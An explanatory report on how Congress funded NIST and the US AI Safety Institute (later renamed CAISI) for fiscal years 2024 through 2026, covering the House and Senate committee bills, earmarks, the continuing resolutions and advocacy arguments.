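# The House FY2025 Commerce-Justice-Science Bill: NIST and the AI Safety Institute

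## How Congress funds NIST and the AI Safety Institute

H.R. 9026 was a bill to fund the US Departments of Commerce and Justice, the science agencies and some related agencies for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025). The House Appropriations Committee sent it to the full House in July 2024. The bill mattered to the US AI Safety Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI models, because the institute had no appropriation of its own and depended on what Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

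Congress considers a Commerce, Justice, Science (CJS) appropriations bill every year. The bill funds NIST along with the Census Bureau, the patent office and the FBI, according to *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research staff. H.R. 9026 never became law, so every amount in it is a proposal. The latest enacted level at that point, meaning the amount in a signed appropriations law, was for fiscal year 2024.

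### NIST, its accounts and the institute

NIST is the national measurement laboratory. Congress founded it as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. Its atomic clock in Boulder, Colorado, supplies the official time that US financial firms use to timestamp their transactions. Its staff calibrate instruments, sell reference materials and help industry write technical standards, but NIST is not a regulator. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* places artificial intelligence mainly under the Information Technology Laboratory, which also handles cybersecurity.

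The institute came out of the Biden administration's AI policy. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, which gave NIST a list of tasks in AI testing and guidance, and the administration announced the institute two days later. NIST described it to Congress as a joint research body that would work with companies, universities and civil society on guidelines, benchmarks and tools for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and would run evaluations of its own. An executive order can assign work but cannot appropriate money, so the institute began life with duties and no funds. (In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.)

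Congress pays for NIST through three accounts:

- Scientific and Technical Research and Services (STRS) covers the laboratories and the AI work, including the institute.
- Industrial Technology Services helps manufacturers. Of its $212.0 million, $175.0 million goes to the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of advice centers in every state and Puerto Rico, and $37.0 million to Manufacturing USA, a group of industry research institutes.
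- Construction of Research Facilities pays for buildings and repairs. These are in poor shape: NIST's *FY 2025* budget summary quotes a National Academies finding that about 63% of its research facilities miss federal standards for acceptable condition.

For the institute, STRS is the account to watch.

### From request to law

Each year's funding process starts with the president's budget request, which agencies supplement with longer justifications sent to the appropriations committees. Subcommittees in each chamber then draft twelve bills, including the CJS bill, and the full committee amends and approves each one. To become law, a bill must then pass both chambers in identical form and be signed by the president. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains that the House usually debates these bills under a special rule from its Rules Committee, while in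 the Senate they have no priority over other legislation. The House committee approved H.R. 9026, but the bill went no further. If no bill is signed by October 1, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that usually funds agencies at the previous year's rate.

The House committee must publish a report with each bill, and the Senate committee normally does the same. The bill often gives an account one lump sum. In the report, the committee explains the sum, divides it among programs and tells the agency what it expects. When the two chambers settle on a final text, their negotiators write a similar document, the explanatory statement, which ranks above both committee reports as a guide to what Congress meant.

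None of this report language is law. The chambers vote on the bill and the president signs it, but neither chamber votes on the report. The Congressional Research Service's *Regular Appropriations Acts* (2021) gives an example of the consequences. In 2013 Congress gave the FBI $500,000 to review how it had carried out the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, and the explanatory statement called for a report on the results, including any new evidence about the attacks. Plaintiffs later sued, saying the FBI's report had left out such evidence. The court dismissed the case because the act funded a review and the statement could not add a duty to report on it.

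Congress can get around this by writing into the act that a particular table or passage in the statement is binding. It commonly uses a weaker clause, which gives the explanatory statement the same standing as one from a conference committee (a panel of members from both chambers). The Congressional Research Service concludes that this clause probably does not turn the statement into law. Section 4 of the 2024 act, which bundled the CJS bill with five others, contains such a clause, and the Congressional Record's *Explanatory Statement Submitted by Mrs. Murray* (2024) refers to that section.

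Agencies mostly obey anyway, since the same committees will write next year's bill. In *Appropriations Report Language*, Drew Aherne (2023), an analyst at the Service, quotes a House committee warning that if an agency ignores the report, the details may go into the statute next time, leaving the agency no room to move money around. Aherne also shows that committees write "encourages" or "urges" when they mean to leave the agency some freedom, and "directs" or "shall" when they want a specific action. Report language that "encourages" NIST to support AI testing is therefore weak, both because the verb leaves NIST some freedom and because the report is not legally binding.

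Spending bills often use a "not to exceed" limitation, which the Congressional Research Service (2016) describes as a cap on what an agency may use for a purpose. "Up to" has the same effect. If Congress allows NIST up to $10 million for the institute, NIST may spend any amount from nothing to $10 million. The phrase also doesn't specify where the money comes from, which in 2024 turned out to matter as much as the amount.

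### Earmarks and the 2024 starting point

NIST's totals are hard to interpret because they include earmarks, which is money that Congress reserves for named outside projects and that NIST cannot use. The House calls earmarks community project funding, and the Senate calls them congressionally directed spending. NIST's earmarks typically go to universities for laboratory equipment or new buildings, and Senate aides gave the news site Axios similar examples. Axios' *Congress stuffs NIST's budget with hundreds of millions in earmarks* put the 2024 earmarks at $303 million, about a fifth of NIST's appropriation. In a June 2024 briefing, Christopher Szakal, then acting director of NIST's Program Coordination Office, labeled the earmarks "pass through".

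This report uses "laboratory funding" to mean STRS minus the earmarks. NIST can spend this money on its own research, and it also covers some central services and standards coordination. The figures below come from NIST and are in millions of dollars.

| | FY2023 enacted | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRS, total | 953.0 | 1,080.0 | 975.0 |
| – laboratory funding | 890.5 | 857.2 | 975.0 |
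| – earmarks | 62.5 | 222.8 | 0.0 |
| Construction, total | 462.3 | 168.0 | 311.5 |
| – NIST's own facilities | 130.0 | 87.8 | 311.5 |
| – earmarks | 332.3 | 80.2 | 0.0 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 212.0 |
| **NIST, total** | **1,627.3** | **1,460.0** | **1,498.5** |

In 2024 STRS grew by $127.0 million, or 13%, while laboratory funding fell by $33.3 million, or almost 4%. The account total alone would therefore suggest that Congress had increased funding for NIST's researchers when it had cut it. The agency's total budget can be misleading in the same way. *FY23 Budget Outcomes* (2023), from the American Institute of Physics, reported that NIST's appropriation rose 32% in 2023, but only half as much excluding earmarks and one-time money.

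A Democratic staffer on the House Science Committee told the trade publication FedScoop that the 2024 cut was the first NIST's research account had ever taken. In the same article, *NSF, NIST appropriations cuts met with disappointment as Biden seeks increases*, a Senate Republican aide answered that the account had received a large increase the year before and was still above its 2022 level. The two statements are compatible, since NIST lost only part of a recent gain, but the cut came just as the executive order was adding to its work.

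The institute got its first money in this same package, which allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million to set it up. A bipartisan group in Congress had wanted $10 million on top of NIST's existing funds, but FedScoop reported that the money would have to come out of the research budget, and the Democratic staffer warned that other research could shrink as a result. In *NIST Budget Update*, Szakal (2024) said that the agency would "reprogram" up to $10 million of the $857 million, moving it from other work within the account. Another of his slides lists the amount as $10.0 million, without "up to", so NIST apparently meant to use the full allowance.

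The institute's $10 million in start-up money was only 1.2% of NIST's laboratory funding, but NIST had limited freedom in where to find it. Szakal listed sixteen areas, from quantum science and cybersecurity to forensic science and graphene, where NIST would keep spending at its 2023 level, in line with the law and its explanatory statement. If it did, both the $33.3 million cut and the start-up money had to come from other areas.

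### What the administration requested for 2025

The president's budget of March 2024 requested $1,498.5 million for NIST. NIST described the request as $128.8 million below the 2024 level in its budget submission to Congress, and as $38.5 million above it in a later summary. The first figure compares the request with the stopgap rate at which NIST was funded before Congress finished the 2024 bill, a rate that still included the previous year's earmarks. The second compares it with the enacted 2024 level.

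Neither comparison is much help with the research budget, because STRS totals can include earmarks. The administration requested $975.0 million for STRS, $105.0 million less than Congress had just enacted. But presidents do not request earmarks for members of Congress, so all $975.0 million was laboratory funding, and the request would have raised that funding by $117.8 million, or about 14%. The House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (2024) lists $28.0 million more for STRS than the administration requested, but $245.7 million of the committee's figure was for earmarks. That left $757.3 million in laboratory funding, far less than the administration wanted.

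The largest increase NIST requested within STRS was $47.7 million for AI research, testing and standards. It would have more than doubled the program, from $35.0 million to $82.7 million and from 28 positions to 72. The next largest increase in the account was $13.9 million for quantum science.

NIST divided the AI increase between the institute and its wider AI program. The institute's part covered guidelines, benchmarks and evaluations, plus competitions and joint projects on red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) and on watermarks that identify AI-generated content. The wider program's part covered research on better ways to evaluate AI systems, the first pieces of a testing infrastructure for advanced models, guidance on transparency, and help for organizations that use NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. NIST offered one performance measure, the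 number of benchmarks it would evaluate on new AI testbeds. With the increase, it projected three in 2025, rising to twelve in 2029. Without the increase, it projected zero in every year.

NIST planned to spend well over half of the increase outside the agency, with $14.0 million for grants and $13.5 million for research contracts. About $5.7 million would have gone to pay and benefits for the new staff. That figure is low partly because NIST assumed hiring would take time, so the 44 new positions would provide only 33 full-time years of work in 2025. Fourteen of the positions were for computer scientists, twelve for IT specialists and ten for social scientists. The social science positions fit the program's plan to study bias and the effects of AI on people as well as the behavior of the models.

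The submission does not split the $47.7 million between the two headings. The increase was not all for the institute, although NIST's public description of it opened with the words "Invest in the United States AI Safety Institute". The staffing list and the spending table cover the increase as a whole, and neither required NIST to give the institute more than a small part of it. The $35.0 million base did not include a known amount for the institute either, because NIST had built its figures on the stopgap rate and not on the 2024 law with its $10 million ceiling. Even if Congress had granted the full request, NIST would have decided the institute's share unless the appropriators specified an amount.

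## The Senate committee's bill and the case for funding the institute

On July 25, 2024, two weeks after the House committee filed its report, the Senate Appropriations Committee voted 26 to 3 to approve its own CJS bill, S. 4795, which proposed more money for NIST than the House bill. The House committee had approved H.R. 9026 by 31 votes to 26, according to the Space Foundation's *Full Committee Markup of the Commerce-Justice-Science Appropriations Act* (2024). Neither bill became law, so the amounts in both are proposals.

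Jeanne Shaheen, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the CJS subcommittee, told her colleagues that the AI Safety Institute was one of the bill's key investments, along with weather satellites and NASA's return to the Moon. Jerry Moran of Kansas, the subcommittee's senior Republican, called the bill fiscally responsible. He praised its support for AI and quantum research at NIST and presented the bill as part of the US response to China.

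The committee's publicity followed the same pattern. The Democrats' summary, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Fiscal Year 2025 Appropriations Bill* (2024), promotes the institute by name. The release with the Republicans' statements, the committee's *Senate Committee Approves FY 2025 Commerce, Justice, and Science Appropriations Bill* (2024), mentions neither NIST nor the institute, and mentions AI only under the National Science Foundation. The lopsided vote is therefore weak evidence that Republicans were enthusiastic about the institute. It did have some Republican support. The office of Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, published the earlier letter asking Shaheen and Moran for $10 million to set it up, a request the office dates to the 2024 bill.

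### The Senate committee's amounts

The committee offered NIST $1,534.8 million, which was $74.8 million more than the 2024 level and $36.3 million more than the request. STRS would have received $1,064.2 million of that, a cut of $15.8 million from 2024. But the text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2025* (2024), reserves $99.1 million of STRS for earmarks, less than half the 2024 amount. In millions of dollars, laboratory funding comes to:

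1,064.244 − 99.093 = 965.151

That is $108.0 million (12.6%) more than in 2024 and $9.8 million less than the request. The Computing Research Association's *FY25 Appropriations Update*, citing the American Institute of Physics, puts the rise at "over 13 percent", but the amounts in the bill give 12.6%.

The committee was much less generous with construction. It offered $245.6 million, including $135.6 million for earmarks, which left $110.0 million for NIST's own facilities. The administration had requested $311.5 million. The committee also labeled $95.0 million of the account as emergency spending, which does not count against legal budget caps. Without that money, the account would have held only $15.0 million more than its earmarks.

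### What the committee wrote about AI

The AI passage is on page 28 of the committee's report, S. Rept. 118-198. The committee allowed NIST up to the requested level for AI research, standards, testing and the institute combined. It told NIST to prioritize AI capabilities that could cause large-scale catastrophic harm, and it encouraged testing of the most capable models before release. The Computing Research Association noted that the committee also praised the institute's creation and NIST's requests for public comment, and directed NIST to continue that work.

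Many readers mistakenly took this to mean that the institute would get $47.7 million. The Democrats' summary contributed to this mistake by saying that the bill "fully funds" the president's request for the institute, and the trade publication MeriTalk repeated the claim. Eric Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Inclusion of AI Funding*, wrote more carefully that NIST could use "up to" $47.7 million to expand and run the institute, but that limit also covered the rest of NIST's AI program.

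The $47.7 million was for all of NIST's AI work, and both the committee and the request left NIST to decide the institute's share. Even the maximum the institute could have received is debatable. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond*, NIST director Laurie Locascio told Congress that the request included $50.0 million for the executive order and the institute together, while the whole AI program would have come to $82.7 million.

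The passage also appeared only in the committee's report. The NIST paragraphs of the bill, S. 4795, do not mention AI. They do make the report's list of earmarks binding, by requiring NIST to fund the listed projects "in the amounts" shown there. The committee used this method to fund university equipment but not AI testing.

The committee's encouragement of testing before release might have helped NIST justify spending money on the tests, but it did not require companies to take part. NIST still needed a developer's agreement to test an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, a month after the committee's vote.

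### The supporters' case

Locascio had made the agency's case on May 22, 2024, before the House Science Committee, which oversees NIST but does not write its budget. She said NIST was on track to meet all its deadlines under the AI executive order, but that things would get "very, very tough" without more money for the institute, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). The 2024 cut had already led to a hiring freeze and the loss of students and postdocs.

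House Republicans were then planning a further 6% cut. Asked whether it would mean losing staff, Locascio said NIST would "have to consider that", according to FedScoop's *NIST would ‘have to consider’ workforce reductions if appropriations cut goes through*. The House committee eventually proposed cutting NIST's total funding by only 3% but its laboratory funding by almost 12%, so her warning about staff also applied to the final House bill.

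A month earlier, on April 23, five outside groups had sent appropriators a letter asking them to fund NIST's $47.7 million AI request in full: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the software trade group BSA, the Center for AI Safety, the Federation of American Scientists and Public Knowledge. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) counted more than 80 signers, and ARI later counted more than 90 (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*). Public Knowledge posted separate House and Senate versions with its *Joint NIST AI Funding Letter to Congress*. In May 2025 it asked House appropriators for the same amount again (Public Knowledge, 2025).

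ARI's David Robusto (2025) made the fullest version of the argument in *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity*. He argues that the AI industry needs common ways to measure and test models, but no single company has a reason to pay for work that its competitors can use for free. If NIST does this work, companies can concentrate on products, and new firms don't have to invent their own tests. He cites the internet as a precedent, because its basic protocols came out of research that the Defense Department funded. He adds that NIST already has the expertise and the industry's trust, and that supporters of its request include OpenAI, Palantir and the American Civil Liberties Union.

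The argument about shared tests is a good reason for public funding, but it doesn't show how much Congress should spend. The list of supporters is impressive mainly because they rarely agree with one another. Companies such as OpenAI also had a commercial interest in common standards, and signing a letter required no sacrifice from them.

*AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warned that the United States was falling behind its allies in testing AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute had hired well-known researchers, including Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, and IAPS doubted that the US institute could compete for such people on its budget. This is the most specific argument for funding the institute itself, since a larger grant program elsewhere in NIST would not have helped it hire.

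Some of the supporters' budget claims were too strong. Robusto wrote that NIST's budget had fallen by over 10% in 2024, and Zoe Lofgren, the House Science Committee's senior Democrat, called a cut of that size "devastating" in Nextgov's *NIST's emerging tech work will be 'very difficult' without sustained funding* (2024). The total fell by 10%, but more than half of the drop was in earmarks. The rest of the budget, which covers NIST's own programs and buildings and its manufacturing centers, fell by about 6%. Robusto also praised the Senate committee for fully funding NIST's request, although it had offered barely a third of what NIST wanted for its own facilities.

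### The case against

The best reply to the case for funding the institute is that Congress was working under spending caps and NIST had other urgent needs. The House Appropriations Committee wrote that even agencies with important missions had to accept reductions because federal spending was growing unsustainably. Whether or not that view is right, any AI increase under an "up to" ceiling had to fit within whatever Congress gave the laboratories.

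Some of that competing work had already suffered. The students and postdocs NIST let go after the 2024 cut had been working on standards for electric vehicles, clinical tests and biology. The buildings were in worse shape. Locascio testified that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars, and that a radiation calibration service in Maryland was out of operation because its building could not maintain the right conditions. NIST wanted $178.3 million to finish modernizing its Radiation Physics building. A member of Congress could reasonably have put those repairs ahead of a new institute that was still meeting its deadlines.

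The strength of this objection depends on the size of the laboratory budget, so it is very strong against a large AI increase under the House bill and fairly weak under the Senate's. The Senate committee's $108.0 million increase could have covered the full $47.7 million for AI, the $13.9 million NIST wanted for quantum science and the $26.0 million for inflation listed in NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024), with about $20 million left over. The House committee would have cut laboratory funding by $99.9 million, so NIST would have had to take almost $148 million out of its other research to give AI its full increase.

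Both chambers faced the same spending caps, which Congress had written into law in 2023. The Senate committee could afford more for NIST partly because it gave the CJS bill a larger share of the available money, which the Computing Research Association describes as a departure from the House approach. It also used emergency labels to get around the caps, applying them to $95.0 million for NIST and $815.0 million for equipment and construction at NOAA, the weather and ocean agency. House negotiators would have had to accept at least some of these measures before NIST could receive the Senate amounts.

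Even with more money to allocate, the Senate committee could not fund every request in full. It gave the Census Bureau the full $1,577.7 million requested but gave the National Science Foundation $633 million less than requested, according to figures from COSSA (2024), an association of social science organizations. NIST's laboratories did well by comparison.

### Where the two committees differed

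The table sets the two offers beside the request. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Request | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, total | 1,498.5 | 1,415.0 | 1,534.8 |
| STRS, total | 975.0 | 1,003.0 | 1,064.2 |
| – earmarks | 0.0 | 245.7 | 99.1 |
| – laboratory funding | 975.0 | 757.3 | 965.2 |
| Construction, including earmarks | 311.5 | 200.0 | 245.6 |
| AI wording | $47.7 million increase for AI research, testing and standards, including the institute | Support for AI research and red-teaming; no AI amount and no mention of the institute | Up to the requested level for AI research, standards, testing and the institute together |

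The committees disagreed most over the laboratory budget, for which the Senate committee offered $207.9 million, or 27%, more than the House committee. Comparing NIST's total funding hides most of this difference. Robusto, for instance, objected that the House would leave NIST $83.5 million below its request, but the shortfall in laboratory funding was $217.7 million.

Earmarks explain less of the gap than one might expect. Across both accounts, the Senate committee reserved $234.7 million for them, nearly as much as the House committee's $245.7 million, but it put more than half of that under construction. The House committee put all of its earmarks in STRS, where they reduced what was left for research. As a result, the House committee offered NIST's own buildings $90.0 million more than the Senate committee did, which made its bill the better one for repairs such as fixing leaking roofs.

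The committees also disagreed about whether to mention the institute and offer it new money. The House committee supported AI research within NIST's "core mission objectives" and allowed NIST to spend up to the requested amount on "critical and emerging technologies" in general. That phrase is broad enough to include AI, so NIST could probably have kept paying for the institute. But the committee gave NIST a smaller budget and no reason to expand the institute. The Senate committee named the institute, put it under a ceiling well above 2024's $10 million, and offered enough laboratory funding to make an increase realistic.

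Only the Senate committee tried to steer the institute's testing, toward catastrophic risks and unreleased models. The House committee came closest when it encouraged NIST to continue evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI in ways that help cybersecurity and biosecurity, but it did not single out the most capable models or suggest when NIST should test them.

The committees agreed on some of the technical work. Both supported red-teaming, and both wanted NIST to work on gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer is asking for something dangerous. The House committee encouraged NIST to make sure that its screening tools guard against pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Members who would not endorse an AI safety institute by name still backed some of the work its supporters wanted it to do.

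## What the continuing resolutions gave NIST and the institute

Congress passed neither committee's bill and instead funded NIST for fiscal year 2025 through three continuing resolutions, two stopgaps and then one that covered the rest of the year. NIST's laboratories received $857.2 million, the same as in 2024, and Congress set aside no new money for the institute.

| Law | Signed | Funded agencies through | Provision for NIST |
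|---|---|---|---|
| P.L. 118-83 | September 26, 2024 | December 20, 2024 | None |
| P.L. 118-158 | December 21, 2024 | March 14, 2025 | None |
| P.L. 119-4 | March 15, 2025 | September 30, 2025 | New, lower amounts for two accounts |

### How a stopgap limits an agency

A stopgap usually sets a spending rate, not a fixed sum. The Congressional Research Service explains that the rate generally comes from taking the previous year's amount and prorating it for the part of the year that the stopgap covers. The first stopgap lasted 81 days, so NIST's laboratory funding for that period, in millions of dollars, was roughly:

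857.2 × 81 ÷ 365 ≈ 190.2

Congress also restricts what agencies do with the money so that their spending doesn't limit its choices in the final bill. The first stopgap, the *Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2024), barred agencies from starting any project or activity that had no funding in 2024. It required them to take "only the most limited funding action" needed to continue existing work, and barred early grant awards that would interfere with Congress's final decisions. Agencies could draw money faster to avoid furloughs, but only after cutting or delaying other administrative costs.

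The institute could continue under these rules because NIST had been allowed to spend money on it in 2024. But the $47.7 million increase that NIST had requested for AI depended on a regular appropriation, and the instruction to do the minimum gave NIST little room to start expanding the institute in the meantime.

An agency with a pressing need can get an exception, which budget staff call an anomaly. The president usually sends Congress a list of proposed anomalies before a stopgap passes, and Congress can accept, change or ignore them. An anomaly would have been the quickest way to get the institute more money in the fall of 2024.

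### The stopgaps of September and December 2024

The House passed the first stopgap 341 to 82 on September 25, 2024, and the Senate passed it 78 to 18 the same day. The stopgap's only special provision for the CJS agencies extended the life of the US Parole Commission.

That law ran out on December 20. President Biden signed the second stopgap, the *American Relief Act, 2025* (2024), a day later. For NIST, its main effect was to move the expiration date to March 14, 2025. This time Congress made exceptions for other CJS agencies, but not for NIST. It let NOAA spend faster on its next weather satellites and the Justice Department spend faster on searching its networks for weaknesses, and it gave the FBI $16.7 million to secure its national security computer systems.

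The December law also provided disaster aid, including $3,370.0 million for CJS agencies. The Congressional Research Service lists $1,043.0 million of this for NOAA, $740.2 million for NASA, and none for NIST.

By March 14, NIST had operated for 165 days, or 45% of the fiscal year, under rules that barred it from starting new activities. Its funding was the same as in 2024, but a research agency gets less out of the same money when it can't begin new projects for five months.

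### The full-year law of March 2025

On March 15, 2025, President Trump signed the *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025). It covered all twelve regular appropriations bills through September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section-by-Section Summary of the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations Act, 2025* (2025). This continuing resolution worked more like an ordinary appropriation because Congress now gave agencies full-year amounts instead of a spending rate.

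The March law also loosened the ban on new activities. The stopgaps had barred agencies from starting anything that lacked funding in 2024, but the March law barred only what Congress had "specifically prohibited" that year. NIST could therefore begin new laboratory work, including AI work, if it found the money within its existing budget.

For most accounts Congress repeated the 2024 amounts, but two NIST accounts were exceptions because they contained earmarks. One section of the law canceled the legal effect of every 2024 earmark. On its own, that section would have left STRS at $1,080.0 million and might have let NIST use the $222.8 million that had gone to outside projects. But another section reset STRS to $857,159,000 and construction to $87,758,000, which took the earmark money out of both accounts. Industrial Technology Services, which had no earmarks, stayed at $212.0 million.

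NIST's total fell 21%, from $1,460.0 million to $1,156.9 million. (NIST's own slides often give $1,157.0 million, the sum of the rounded parts.) The Congressional Research Service lists six CJS accounts that the law cut, and NIST's construction account lost the largest share of its funding, at 47.8%. The entire $303.1 million reduction in NIST's total came from earmarks, and Congress left the money for NIST's own research and buildings unchanged.

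The continuing resolution gave NIST's laboratories $99.9 million more than the House bill would have and $108.0 million less than the Senate bill would have. NIST got $87.8 million for its own facilities, less than the House committee's $200.0 million or the Senate committee's $110.0 million. Without earmarks, the House bill would have given NIST slightly more in total, $1,169.3 million compared with the $1,156.9 million it received. The House committee wanted to move money from research to repairs, but the continuing resolution kept the old division.

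Szakal showed in June 2025 how NIST planned to use the smaller construction budget. The list was mostly basic maintenance, with nothing like the large modernization projects in the request. It included replacing air handling units, changing the filters in the nanotechnology clean room, and starting to replace the emergency generators at the Boulder campus. NIST also planned a temporary above-ground steam line on the Maryland campus.

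NIST might also not have received all the construction money in the Senate committee's bill, which labeled $95.0 million of it as emergency spending. Congress usually makes such money available only if the president agrees that it is for an emergency. In March 2025 the White House agreed to only $1,441 million of the $2,000 million in emergency funds for CJS agencies. NIST lost nothing because none of its 2025 money carried the label, but under the Senate bill, most of its repair budget could have depended on the same decision.

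### What flat funding cost

Keeping the laboratories at $857.2 million still reduced what they could buy. NIST's 2025 request had included $26.0 million to cover higher pay and prices for existing work. Congress provided none of it, so NIST had to find savings equal to about 3% of its laboratory budget.

The projected $26.0 million loss to inflation came on top of the $33.3 million that the laboratories had lost in 2024, for a total of $59.3 million, not counting inflation during 2024. The projection dates from early 2024, so the true figure may have been somewhat different, especially once NIST's payroll began to shrink. Still, $26.0 million is more than twice what NIST had been allowed to spend on the institute.

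### The $10 million for AI

In his June 2025 briefing, Szakal said NIST planned to invest $10.0 million of its existing laboratory funds in AI during fiscal year 2025, and another $8.0 million in quantum science. The AI money was for research, methods for testing and evaluating AI systems, technical guidance, standards and best practices.

This amount may not have been the institute's budget. Szakal's slide does not mention the institute, and the work he listed covers most of what NIST does on AI, including frameworks and standards that predate the institute. Still, the amount equals the 2024 ceiling, and in both years the money came out of the laboratories' existing funds. The amount can't have been everything NIST spent on AI, since the program's base in the 2025 request was already $35.0 million.

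The $10.0 million was most likely the amount NIST meant to direct to AI beyond its regular program, with some or all of it going to the institute. NIST did not publish the split, but either way there is no sign that the institute grew much. The $10.0 million was about a fifth of the requested increase of $47.7 million, and the institute could have received more only if NIST had also given it part of the regular AI budget.

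Even this was only a plan. The March law gave the Commerce Department 45 days, until April 29, to send the appropriations committees a spending plan. In June, with less than four months of the fiscal year left, Szakal's timeline still marked Congress's approval of NIST's plan as an estimate.

It is less clear whether the 2024 ceiling still applied. In a May letter to Senate appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and 23 other organizations, including Anthropic, said that existing law allowed NIST to use up to $10 million a year for the institute and that the March law had extended this arrangement through September.

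The letter's account of the ceiling seems right as a description of how NIST was likely to behave, but it is doubtful as a statement of law. The letter cites the 2024 explanatory statement, which was not itself law. The March law continued the conditions in the 2024 appropriations acts, but it did not make the statement one of them. In the provisions that matter for NIST, Congress referred to explanatory statements only to cancel earmarks and to say how detailed the spending plans should be. The March law carried forward the CJS part of the 2024 act for NIST, and the clause that had given the 2024 statement extra weight was outside that part.

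NIST probably could have spent more than $10 million on the institute without breaking the law, but it had good reasons not to. The committees that had suggested that limit would review its spending plan and write its next budget, and any extra money would have had to come from laboratories that were already absorbing inflation. The tight laboratory budget was probably a bigger obstacle than the limit.

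### The staff losses

By May 2025, NIST had also lost about 420 employees, according to Szakal, through voluntary departures and cuts to probationary staff, who are generally recent hires with weaker job protections. The voluntary routes he listed were early retirement, buyouts, and the Deferred Resignation Program, which let federal employees agree to resign and stay on the payroll for some months.

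A year before these losses, NIST's director had warned that a cut in appropriations might force the agency to shed staff. Congress then kept laboratory funding level, but NIST still lost hundreds of people through the new administration's effort to shrink the federal workforce. The Senate committee's larger budget would not necessarily have prevented this, because the resignation and retirement offers did not depend on NIST's funding.

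NIST as a whole lost 420 people, more than nine times the 44 positions that the 2025 request would have added to its AI program. Szakal did not say how many of the 420 had worked on AI or at the institute, so it's unclear how much testing capacity was lost. NIST was still assessing the effects on its programs in June.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Supporters of the institute had also tried to give it a firmer legal basis. The Senate considered S. 4178, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024), with sections on the institute and on places to test AI systems. A House bill, H.R. 9497, would have set up a similar center at NIST. Neither became law before that Congress ended in January 2025.

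Such a law would have made the institute harder to change or close, though it would not have funded it, because Congress normally authorizes and funds programs in separate laws. Without one, the Commerce Department could reorganize the institute, and on June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Szakal's briefing came eight days later, which may be why his AI slide used neither name.

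Efforts to write the body into law continued after the renaming. H.R. 8516, a bill in the Congress that took office in January 2025, has a section on CAISI under the heading of standards, testing and evaluations.

### Funding for 2026 and 2027

The Trump administration's first full budget request, for fiscal year 2026, proposed much deeper cuts to NIST than the House committee had. It included $707.2 million for the laboratories, $50.1 million less than the committee had proposed for 2025, and no money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership.

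Congress rejected most of that. Trump signed the 2026 CJS bill on January 23, 2026, as part of a three-bill package, H.R. 6938 (Federation of American Scientists, *Gil on the Hill February 2026*, 2026). It gave NIST its first regular appropriation since 2024. The figures below, in millions of dollars, are from a March 2026 briefing by Szakal and NIST budget director Thomas Gates.

| | FY2024 enacted | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted |
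|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory funding | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 |
| STRS earmarks | 222.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 405.3 |
| NIST's own facilities | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 |
| Construction earmarks | 80.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 257.9 |
| Industrial Technology Services | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| **NIST, total** | **1,460.0** | **1,156.9** | **831.9** | **1,847.1** |

NIST's total rose by 60%, but its laboratories lost $13.3 million. Earmarks returned at $663.2 million, more than double their 2024 level and over a third of everything Congress appropriated for NIST. Chris MacKenzie nevertheless celebrated a "major increase" for NIST, citing the rise in the total, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, a press release from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The buildings budget did get a real increase of $40.2 million, although NIST says recurring costs now take about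 $57 million of it each year.

According to MacKenzie's release, the 2026 bill allows up to $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement. That is $20 million more than the AI program's base in the 2025 request but well below the $82.7 million NIST sought for the program that year. The money has to come from a slightly smaller laboratory budget. The release gives no separate amount for CAISI.

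NIST planned to protect its work on communications networks, cybersecurity, measurement services, and critical and emerging technologies, a category that normally includes AI. It would spread the $13.3 million cut over its other work. Congress had finished the bill almost four months into the fiscal year, and in late March the executive branch was still reviewing NIST's spending plan.

At that point, the budget request for fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, had not yet reached Congress. The Commerce Department had finished its part, the White House budget office was still reviewing it, and NIST expected the House and Senate committees to write separate bills again.
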